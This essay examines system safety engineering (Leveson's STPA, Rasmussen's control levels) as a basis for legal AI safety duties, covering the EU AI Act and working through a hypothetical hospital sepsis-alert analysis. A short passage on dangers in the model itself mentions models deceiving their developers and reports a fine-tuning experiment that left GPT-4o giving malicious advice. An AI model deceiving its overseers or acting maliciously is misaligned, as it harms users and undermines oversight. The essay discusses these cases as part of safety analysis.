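# System safety as a basis for legal safety requirements on AI

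## System safety, product safety law and risk-based regulation in outline

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies, eliminates and controls hazards in a whole system throughout its life. It began in American military aviation and missile programmes in the 1950s and spread to spaceflight and later to software. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of a machine together with its operators, the company that runs it and the company's regulators. Several engineers and lawyers have proposed system safety as a basis for legal safety requirements on artificial intelligence (AI). Existing AI law instead draws mostly on product safety law, which allows a product onto the market only if it meets set safety requirements, and risk-based regulation, which imposes burdens that rise with estimated risk. The European Union's AI Act combines the two.

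### Origins in aerospace

After the Second World War, aircraft engineers learned mainly from crashes. Investigators reconstructed an accident, designers changed the aircraft to prevent a recurrence, and the change eventually entered the standards. This approach was called "fly-fix-fly". *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003), citing an earlier textbook, reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that 8,547 people died in those losses. The Air Force attributed most of its accidents to pilot error. Many flight engineers in industry thought this too simple, and argued that designers should build safety into an aircraft just as they build in performance and structural strength. C. O. Miller, a pioneer of aviation safety, made a similar argument in a 1954 seminar paper, which may contain the first use of the term "system safety".

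Intercontinental missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be put down to pilot error, the usual explanation. On the Atlas and Titan programmes, each designer and manager was responsible for his own component, and nobody was responsible for how the components fitted together. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet entering service. According to an Air Force manual that Leveson quotes, one silo was lost because its designers had worked out the counterweights of its lift only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing. They had not considered that the crew would have to lower the fuelled missile after an exercise. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell.

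Correcting the faults that investigators found would have cost so much that the United States retired the weapon and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. Minuteman was the first weapon whose contracts required a formal system safety programme. The Air Force published a specification for such programmes in 1962, and in June 1969 the Department of Defense issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, and required a programme for everything it bought. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. System safety was therefore binding almost from the start, but through a customer's contracts rather than legislation governing an industry. The customer could also drop the requirement. The Department abolished its military standards in 1994 and later brought this one back in what Leveson considers a watered-down form.

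Commercial aviation and nuclear power took a different approach, which Leveson does not claim was wrong. Their designs change slowly, so engineers can learn a great deal from past accidents, and regulators supervise both industries tightly. Missile and space engineers had new technology and few chances to test it. Where nuclear warheads were involved, they could not tolerate even a first accident to learn from.

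### Rasmussen and Leveson

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at the Risø National Laboratory, extended the idea of the system to include management and government. His group started by designing control systems for hazardous industrial plants. After studying accident records, the group widened its focus from machinery to operators, then to managers, and finally to legislation. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen drew all of these as levels of one structure, with government at the top and the hazardous physical process at the bottom. Laws, company policies and work plans pass down through the levels, while incident reports, safety reviews and other observations pass up. In this model, safety is a control problem in which people at every level try to keep the process within safe limits, usually with incomplete information about its state.

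Rasmussen also explained why such control tends to weaken. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. A plant with several layers of protection can lose one without visible effect, so nobody sees how close the plant has come to the limit of safe operation. Many small, locally sensible decisions then move the organisation towards an accident.

The release of toxic gas from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, in December 1984 fits this account closely. It killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) recounts that a worker washing out pipes closed the valves between them and a chemical tank, but the valves leaked, and no one had inserted the metal disk meant to back them up. The Indian government blamed human error, and Union Carbide's lawyers argued sabotage. But managers had already switched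 off the tank's refrigeration to save money, raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C accordingly, halved the operating and maintenance staff, and abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Auditors had reported leaking valves and missing disks two years earlier, but nobody had made sure that the plant fixed these problems. Leveson concludes that if the worker's job had gone properly that day, something else would have set off an accident. This can't be proved, but a similar, milder leak the year before supports it.

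Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought software into the discipline. As she points out in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, engineers devised the older accident models to explain failures of physical devices in fairly simple systems. Software does not wear out or snap, and according to Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, it does exactly what its designers intended in most accidents that involve it. On the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, every part worked to specification, but the software registered noise from a sensor in the landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent. Leveson therefore describes accidents as failures to enforce limits on how the parts of a system behave together. Most proposals for AI start from her method for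 finding those limits, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

### The basic terms, and a valve in a chemical plant

Leveson's white paper describes an accident that helps explain the vocabulary. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the valves for catalyst flowing into a reactor and cooling water flowing to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

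A *loss* is an outcome that those concerned will not accept, such as poisoned neighbours or a polluted river in the case of this plant. System safety has always covered losses other than death and injury. Space engineers include the failure of a mission, and for an AI system the wrongful denial of a benefit could count as a loss.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. Here the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals. Whether the release hurts anyone depends on the wind and on where people live, which the plant's designers do not control. Leveson's definition excludes any state that a system must be in to do its job. Flying is therefore not a hazard, even though an aeroplane in the air might crash, but it is a hazard for two aeroplanes to be closer together than the minimum separation. On her account, a system has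 no uniquely correct list of hazards, only a list that the people with a stake in the system agree on. Engineers can work with such a list, but a legislature would have to decide whose agreement counts.

*Risk* is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. System safety engineers use the concept, but they start from hazards, partly because good estimates of risk rarely exist when designers make the important choices. Leveson also objects that if the engineers at the English plant had known enough about the fatal sequence to estimate its probability, they would have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve.

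*Reliability* is how consistently a component does what it was specified to do. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and report how often it opens on command, but this doesn't show that the valve is safe, because safety depends on what flows through the valve, what it connects to and when it opens. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless without that context. Both valves in the English plant were reliable on the day of the accident, and better ones would not have prevented it. A valve can also fail without causing an accident, for example by jamming while the plant is empty. Miller had already warned that understanding the difference between safety and reliability requires distinguishing hazards from failures.

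A *safety constraint* is a rule on a system's behaviour that keeps the system out of a hazardous state. The English plant needed a rule that no catalyst enters the reactor until enough cooling water is flowing. This rule concerns how two valves work together, so an engineer who examined either valve alone would not find it.

The *safety control structure* consists of all the actors and mechanisms that enforce the constraints, and the feedback each receives. At a chemical plant it includes the computer, the operators who respond to alarms, the engineers who wrote the instruction to freeze the controls, the managers who set the maintenance budget, the inspectors, the local authority that decides whether houses are allowed next to the plant, and the legislature. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so each needs information about what is happening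 as well as some power to act.

The plant, the people who run it or live near it, and the institutions and rules around both make up a *socio-technical system*. The analyst chooses where to draw the system's boundary. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends that designers draw it around whatever they can control, and says they can be responsible only for what lies inside it. The plant's designers are responsible for the release of gas, while the local authority is responsible for the houses. This principle is about responsibility as much as engineering, and it matters a good deal for legal duties.

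Lastly, the *lifecycle* is the series of stages from conception through design, deployment, operation and change to retirement. Leveson repeats an estimate from 1980 that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety in the earliest stages of a project. Software played a smaller part then, but the reasoning still holds, since moving a valve on a drawing costs much less than moving it in a finished plant. Safety also depends on the later stages, because towns grow towards factories, staff leave, and managers turn off refrigeration units.

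Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied these terms to AI. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a socio-technical AI system as the combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. The AI model is then a component roughly like the valve, in that a laboratory can measure its accuracy but its safety depends on its surroundings.

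### Two models of regulation and the AI Act

Product safety law concentrates on the point at which a product reaches the market. In Europe, the legislature sets safety requirements for a class of products, such as machinery or medical devices, and standards bodies write technical specifications that give manufacturers a recognised way to meet them. Before a product goes on sale or into service, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the product meets its legal requirements. Market surveillance authorities can check products afterwards and act against those that fall short. Most of the duties rest on the manufacturer. In the chemical plant example, this kind of law requires the maker of a valve to show that it withstands the pressure on its label.

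Risk-based regulation bases an activity's legal duties on how much harm it might do. The *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal regulator, states the principle for AI: "the higher the risk posed by an AI application, the stricter the regulation." Legislators usually apply it by sorting activities into categories in advance and attaching duties to each category. Such a law would put a plant that stores toxic gas in a higher category than a bakery, with stricter duties, before anyone had examined that particular plant. The approach appeals because it is proportionate. A spam filter is subject to few duties or none, and the regulator can spend its effort elsewhere.

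The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, combines the two models. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) provides for harmonised rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, along with prohibitions and specific requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk: banned practices (nine of them, including social scoring), high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU product law already covers, for example in robot-assisted surgery, or because it has a listed use such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name. Some fall on the deployer, who uses the system in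 their work under their own authority. These duties do not yet apply. Standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products.

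The Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" are far from Leveson's starting point. The European Commission's copy of *Article 3* defines an AI system as "a machine-based system", so the caseworker who reads its output and the office that hears appeals are outside the "system", even where the Act gives the deployer duties. The same article defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU's general product safety regulation of 2023 uses almost the same formula, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry reproduces. A system safety engineer uses "hazard" to mean the state of a whole organisation shortly before something goes wrong, and neither definition covers that.

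A legislature can attach safety duties to the AI product, to a risk category, or to the system in which the AI is used. It can also combine these approaches, as the EU has done with the first two. The three approaches lead to different results in a case like the English reactor. If the law had required only that each component meet its specification, nobody at the plant would have broken it. A high-risk classification would have brought more inspection, and an inspector might or might not have noticed the instruction to freeze the controls. A duty on the whole system would have covered the missing constraint directly, but the legislature would have had to decide whether to place it on the programmers who followed the instruction, the engineers who wrote it, or the company that employed the engineers.

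## The argument for regulating the whole system and not the model

A duty on a whole system is harder to draft than a duty on a product, so people who propose one need to explain why product duties fall short. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety emerges from the interactions between the parts of a system.
2. Nobody can therefore certify a single part, such as an AI model, as safe on its own.
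3. Developers, users and institutions share control over the interactions.
4. Legal safety duties should therefore address the system.

### From interactions to duties

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call a property emergent if it has a simple description in terms of the whole system and a needlessly complicated one in terms of its parts. They count safety as emergent partly because accidents can happen even when every part follows its specification. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe gave predictive policing as an AI example, which Dobbe repeats in the 2022 chapter. Developers adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs satisfy some measure of fairness. The officers who use it still decide whom to stop, and they make more arrests in neighbourhoods that the police already patrol heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next version.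 The bias returns even though the adjustment worked as intended. Testing the model alone can't reveal this bias, because it arises from what officers do with the output.

Evidence about a part may also stop being valid when the part is used in another system. Kroll and colleagues recount that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

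Certificates for parts are still useful. An engineer can certify that a part behaves in a certain way under stated conditions, and whoever assembles the system needs to know that. But nobody can certify that a part is safe regardless of conditions, and for an AI model the conditions are hard to list. They include the organisation that uses it. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) compares a multinational that has lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that buys an off-the-shelf AI tool and has little capacity to supervise it. The EU AI Act puts both in the same risk class.

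Dobbe's chapter lists four things that a controller, human or machine, needs to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act on the process, feedback about its state, and a model of how it works. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose AI model. The developer, the hospital and the doctor who uses the tool each have only some of what a controller needs. The developer understands the model better than anyone but gets little feedback from the wards. The hospital sees its own patients, but *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) points out that organisations deploying general-purpose AI often have no access to the model or its training and test data, so they can't accurately assess how likely it is to cause harm. The doctor can overrule the tool but can't hire more staff when the department is too busy to check it.

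The fact that safety depends on the whole system is not enough to justify a law. The safety of a kitchen knife also depends on who uses it and where, but few people think knives need a system-wide safety regime. Supporters of regulation also have to show that the harm could be serious, and that the people who share control won't coordinate well enough unless the law makes them. Kroll and colleagues offer past disasters as evidence. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department's stress test showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues argue that regulation should improve the ability of those who control and deploy AI to notice risks and act on them.

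Disasters are a biased sample, because investigators rarely examine organisations that ignore a warning without causing a disaster. They still show that knowing about a hazard is often not enough to make an organisation act. A legal duty could help, provided the law places it on a specific party.

### Leveson's seven lessons

Dobbe's chapter takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and draws a consequence for AI from each.

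| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Find and eliminate hazards in the whole system | Hazard analysis that informs both the design and the institutions around it |
| Chains of events can't adequately describe accidents | Set constraints on people and organisations as well as technology | Accident models based on constraints |
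| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | State the conditions for safe control explicitly | The four requirements for a controller |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Align what designers, operators and affected people expect of the system | Designs that let operators act in several ways, act in steps and undo mistakes |
| Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis | STPA |
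| Systems migrate towards higher risk | Watch for unsafe changes during operation | Audits, investigations and incident reporting |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build organisations that learn | A "just culture", in which staff feel safe to report problems |

Dobbe offers this as advice to designers, managers and policymakers, not as a draft statute, but a 2016 crash in Florida suggests how it might lead to duties. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay attentive. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers but also found that the car's design permitted long periods of inattention and that its control system could not identify a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe infers that the car needs better safeguards against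 prolonged disengagement, and that its vision system should either detect predictable obstacles such as crossing lorries or operate only where its errors can't create a hazard. These constraints all concern the car's design, so in this case analysing the whole system leads to duties that a product law could also impose.

Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to specify how they and their surroundings will behave. The methods also affect who holds power, because someone has to decide what the model of the system includes. Dobbe wants vulnerable people to take part in that decision. Dobbe also notes that an analysis may show that an organisation should not use AI for the task at all.

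### The reply to the International AI Safety Report

In January 2025 a group of 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025) replied a week later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objecting to two entries in the report's glossary. One defined a "system" as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe considers this only the technical part of an AI system, because it leaves out the users, the organisation and its working rules. People who use this definition will tend to overlook remedies outside the technical part, such as training requirements, work protocols and bans.

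The report defined "safety" as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and gave misuse and costly malfunctions among its examples. Dobbe objects that a harmful output is something a model produces, whereas safety depends on what happens next. Dobbe sees the same confusion in the report's conclusion that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, which is a finding about the reliability of models. Dobbe credits the report with recommending system safety approaches, though it did so in its chapter on managing risk and not in the executive summary that most policymakers would read.

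*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reworded both entries. Safety now means that an AI system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. This answers part of Dobbe's complaint, since the definition now concerns harm instead of outputs. But the report still defines a system as a combination of models and other components, "such as a chat interface". The two entries fit together badly, because whether misuse leads to harm depends largely on users and the institutions that restrain them, and the definition of a system includes neither.

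The 2026 glossary has a separate entry for reliability, and its entry for STPA correctly describes a method that looks beyond the failure of single components. But the glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, which would make flying a hazard. The report lists system safety analysis as one of 14 methods for analysing and evaluating risk, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and model evaluations for important release decisions. The report has therefore adopted some of Dobbe's vocabulary, but in practice much still depends on tests of models.

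### Reliability tested on two examples

Dobbe's reply illustrates both halves of Leveson's claim about reliability, with facial recognition as the example of reliability without safety. As these systems become more accurate, malicious people can use them more effectively to marginalise particular individuals or groups. The example works only on a broad view of safety. Habli classes malicious harm as a security event and reserves "safety" for unintended harm. Under that definition, one could accept everything Dobbe writes about facial recognition and still call an accurate system safe.

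Kroll and colleagues describe a case without malice. Developers in the United States built a model to identify patients who needed extra care, and they used healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. I think this is the better example, and it still fits Habli's narrower usage.

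Dobbe uses weather prediction in aviation as an example of safety without high reliability. AI forecasts are sometimes wrong, which may be costly but is usually acceptable, because real-time measurements can correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. The example proves a little less than Leveson's wording suggests, since airlines can tolerate an unreliable forecast only because they can depend on the measurements and the pilots. A system can therefore be safe without any particular part being highly reliable, as long as some of its parts are.

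The arrangement also works because pilots are already flying the aircraft. Kroll and colleagues cite 1983 research that found people make poor backups for automation when they are not in active control, because they grow complacent and lose track of the situation. An office that told a clerk to watch an AI model and step in when it failed would therefore lack what makes fallible forecasts safe.

A legal minimum for forecast accuracy might be the wrong requirement, since airlines can plan around errors if they know how often and under what conditions the forecasts go wrong. This is an argument for requiring the developer to measure and disclose errors, even where the law tolerates them. It also reconciles Leveson with Kroll and colleagues, who call the verification of components necessary, because a designer can use a part that is not very reliable but must know how reliable it is. Raji and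 Dobbe similarly advised people to expect models to fail and to scrutinise the safeguards that take over when they do.

Much AI safety research has concentrated on reliability. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023 and sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning flawed or unusual data that make a model perform badly. They compare research on such problems with reliability engineering, and regard AI safety as a natural extension of system safety. Dobbe would say that much of the same work confuses reliability with system safety. But the review can't settle how far researchers neglect context, because it excluded papers whose findings applied only to one narrow area, as those of studies of AI in a particular hospital or police force often would.

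### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" brings in the context, which includes the other software and hardware, the physical surroundings, the people who work with the AI, and social conditions such as a hospital's reliance on technology to make up for a shortage of staff. Habli also considers biases in the training data, so the causes of harm can lie anywhere from data collection to user behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, make the same distinction between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and complain that attention is moving towards safe AI when it should be moving towards safe use.

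Habli wants a broad definition of harm that includes discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions, but he wants engineers to keep using the specialist methods they have developed for physical and psychological harm. A law based on this view could cover many kinds of loss without treating them all the same way.

Unlike Leveson, Habli puts risk at the centre, because people can rarely avoid harm completely. Kroll and colleagues are closer to Leveson. They take a safety claim to mean that the system avoids losses in every foreseen state, and they distinguish this from risk management, which keeps the probability of loss below a tolerable level. A legislature could accept the argument for system duties on either view, but on Habli's it would also have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Habli thinks the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, should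 take part in that decision.

### Replacing product rules or adding to them

The strong thesis is that the law should replace product rules with duties on the system, and the weak thesis is that it should add those duties to the product rules.

Some engineers use language that suggests the strong thesis. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after a workshop on Leveson's methods that to speak of "AI safety" is to mistake a component for a system. Snover wrote, "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are" (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). But Snover, Bloomfield and Rushby are discussing how to build systems and gain confidence in them, which does not commit them to repealing anything.

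The authors who discuss regulation hold the weak thesis. Dobbe writes in the reply that product safety may form part of the response, and that authorities should prepare further measures to complement the AI Act's product standards. Dobbe comes closest to the strong thesis in doubting that general-purpose AI can be safe at all. Terren calls the Act important groundwork but objects that its duties on deployers are mostly procedural, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, and do not test whether an institution has the capacity and incentives to use AI responsibly. Kroll and colleagues say they do not dismiss technical work on models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) accepts that safeguards on models are necessary but denies that they are sufficient.

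Establishing the strong thesis would require showing that product rules are useless or harmful. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* suggests that AI labs may make the conditions of deployment less safe by focusing only on individual models. Product rules might have a similar effect if, for example, a hospital stopped checking a tool because it had passed its assessment. But the obvious remedy is to make clear what the assessment covers, and the hospital would still be worse off without an assessment.

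Shared control also counts against the strong thesis. If the hospital can't see inside the model, it will struggle to meet a duty to use it safely without information from the developer. A large hospital might get this information by contract, but a small one has little bargaining power. Requiring developers to provide it as a condition of sale helps both.

### Chinese, German and Dutch proposals

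Chinese scholars have published rival drafts of a general AI law. In *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"), from a symposium on the drafts, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the view that AI has both technical and social attributes. This view is compatible with regulating the whole system but does not require it.

More specific proposals differ over where control should lie. Zhou (2024), in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* ("Platform Governance of Safety Risks from AI Foundation Models"), gives a central role to the companies that run the model platforms, because they can find and reduce risks in their own models. Zhou admits that these companies favour their own interests and don't have enough computing power for tests. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), proposes rules on safety thresholds, worst cases, redundancy and fault tolerance to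 prevent an AI equivalent of Chernobyl. Planning for the worst case resembles Leveson's definition of a hazard.

Another Chinese paper, *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, reaches a similar position through logic. Engineers can prove the answers to some safety questions in advance, but for others they can at best discover that a system is unsafe once it is running. The paper therefore recommends shifting from proof beforehand to control during operation, through measures such as isolation, graded permissions and the ability to reverse a change. All of these are controls around the model that someone has to operate.

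In Germany, Rohrßen (2024) calls the AI Act the product safety law for artificial intelligence in *KI & CE*. This describes existing law, so it supports Dobbe's account of the Act more than the remedy Dobbe proposes.

Dutch work connects most directly with Leveson's discipline. *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024), produced in cooperation with the Dutch data protection authority, uses system safety to describe algorithms in the administration of work and welfare. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) combines the method with an analysis of the actors involved. Two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, have proposed a narrower approach. Their bill, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen* ("Framework Act on the Testing of Algorithms"), would require qualitative and quantitative testing of the algorithms that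 government uses for risk profiling, to protect people from discrimination. Such a test could catch a biased algorithm, but it would be less likely to catch the kind of loop that Raji and Dobbe described unless the testers also studied what officials did with the algorithm's results.

### Dangers in the model itself

Some dangers seem to lie in the model before anyone deploys it. A model might be able to help design a biological weapon, or might deceive its own developers, no matter who later buys it. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure code, after which it gave malicious advice in response to unrelated requests. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues for regulating AI as a technology and not only in its particular applications. If this is right, a law that applies only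 once a model has a particular use will come too late.

Kroll and colleagues decline to discuss this kind of risk. They reject questions about disasters "from AI" itself and about hypothetical future inventions because they think such questions draw attention away from harm in real systems. This is a poor answer because system safety developed partly around nuclear missiles, where engineers had to guard against accidents that had never happened.

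Even during development, a model belongs to a system. That system includes the researchers who train the model, the tools and networks it can reach, and the staff who guard its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run. An untested model that can reach the company's network is a hazard in Leveson's sense, as are weights that outsiders can copy, and the company can impose constraints against both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that tests shortly before public release are inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. This argument supports placing duties on the company as a system rather than relying on a single test at release.

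Some laws already apply that early. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks during development as well as after release. Singhal still objects that AI companies write their own safety frameworks, which California now requires large developers to publish. The developer chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Singhal calls this security, meaning the enforcement of a boundary that its owner drew, and argues that safety would require a level of risk that society accepts. Singhal leaves open how well the frameworks work in practice.

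The objection is partly right. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither a hospital nor a regulator can recall every copy, so the only dependable constraint may be that the developer never trains or never publishes such a model. Leveson prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it afterwards. For a model of this kind, a system analysis could therefore lead to a duty about the model itself, just as the analysis of the Florida crash led to duties about the car's design.

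## How a hazard analysis becomes a list of legal duties

If a law simply required everyone involved to keep an AI system safe, a hospital or software company would not know what it had to do, and a court would struggle to say who had failed to do it. Leveson's method, STPA, can make such a duty specific. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical instructions for applying it to real systems, including organisations. The analyst takes four steps:

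1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions by a controller that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how those unsafe actions could come about.

To see how these steps lead to duties, suppose a hospital buys software that reads patients' records and sounds an alarm when a patient probably has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. A doctor then decides whether to start antibiotics. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have sepsis. The software sounds an alarm for 80% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alarm for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). This produces 400 true alarms and 950 false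 ones. Staff can't tell them apart at first sight and act on 90% of each kind, so 360 septic patients receive treatment because of an alarm.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they are not willing to lose. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems. One was a real sepsis alert for premature babies, which a Dutch hospital was running for research without letting doctors use its alarms. The losses they listed for it included a baby's death or injury, wasted time, loss of patients' privacy and damage to the doctor's reputation. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, use STPA as part of an ethics check on a tool that shortlists job applicants, and give loss of fairness as an example.

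A legislature could not adopt such lists unchanged, because they include losses such as damage to a doctor's reputation, which matters to the hospital but which few people would want a safety law to prevent. The statute would have to say which losses count. For the hypothetical hospital, two losses are enough: death or lasting injury from sepsis, and harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

The hazards are then that a patient has sepsis and is not receiving treatment, and that a patient is receiving antibiotics without good grounds for suspecting sepsis. The second hazard includes "good grounds" because doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory results arrive. Some of the patients they treat will turn out not to have sepsis, but treating them is part of the system's job, so it is not a hazard, just as flying is not a hazard for an aircraft. Reversing each hazard gives a first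 safety constraint, for example that every patient with sepsis must receive treatment in time. This constraint doesn't mention the software, so the hospital could meet it without any alerts and could still violate it with excellent ones.

Rismani and colleagues drew their system boundaries around the processes of collecting data, developing the model and using it on the ward, rather than around the model alone. They did so because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns. Examining data collection revealed an easily missed hazard. Hospital records contain information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test. A model trained on this information could do very well on past records but be useless on the ward, because it would sound the alarm only after the doctor had suspected sepsis.

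### The control structure and the process model

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who can constrain whom. Downward arrows show control actions, such as orders, settings and prescriptions, and upward arrows show feedback. The patient's condition is at the bottom of the hospital's diagram. Doctors act on it with tests and antibiotics and receive feedback from vital signs and laboratory results. Managers control the doctors' work through staffing and protocols. The vendor controls the software through design and updates, and a regulator decides whether the vendor may sell it and on what conditions.

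The alert's position in the control structure depends on the hospital's rules. Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams for the Dutch system. In one, doctors may ignore the alert, so it is feedback and the doctor is the highest controller. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to follow the alert, so it is a controller above the doctor. A hospital could switch from the first arrangement to the second with a memo to staff, without altering any software. A law that relied on the vendor's description of the product as "decision support" would treat the alert the same before and after the change.

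Every controller needs the four things Dobbe lists: a goal, the power to act, observations of the process, and a model of how the process works. This *process model* can be a doctor's understanding of a patient or a set of variables in a computer. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller's process model doesn't match the real process. Thomas (2024), who wrote the handbook with Leveson, gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes in much the same way as the Mars Polar Lander. A false touchdown signal changes the computer's process model to "on the ground", so the computer disables the thrusters, as it should after a real landing.

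Dobbe also uses the four conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials relied on a risk classification system that used illegitimate inputs, so the observations were poor. Nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, and the system's goals included no safeguard against one. Dobbe argues that a proper process model would have led to safety constraints against unjustified accusations, including a proper way for families to challenge a decision.

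### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities. The controller might not take the action, might take it when it shouldn't, might take it too early, too late or out of order, or might stop it too soon or too late. The last possibility applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a course of antibiotics.

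| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Held too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sounds an alarm | The patient has sepsis | The patient doesn't have sepsis and staff already have too many alarms | The doctor already suspects sepsis | The alarm clears before anyone sees it |
| Doctor gives antibiotics | The patient has sepsis | There are no good grounds to suspect sepsis | The doctor waits for a result that takes a day | The course continues after tests rule out sepsis |
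| Vendor changes the alarm threshold | The hospital's patients have changed | The ward can't handle the extra alarms | The change arrives before staff know about it | Not applicable |

A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the control action, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter because the same action can be safe on one ward and unsafe on another. An extra false alarm does little harm on a quiet ward, but on a busy one it may delay the response to a true alarm.

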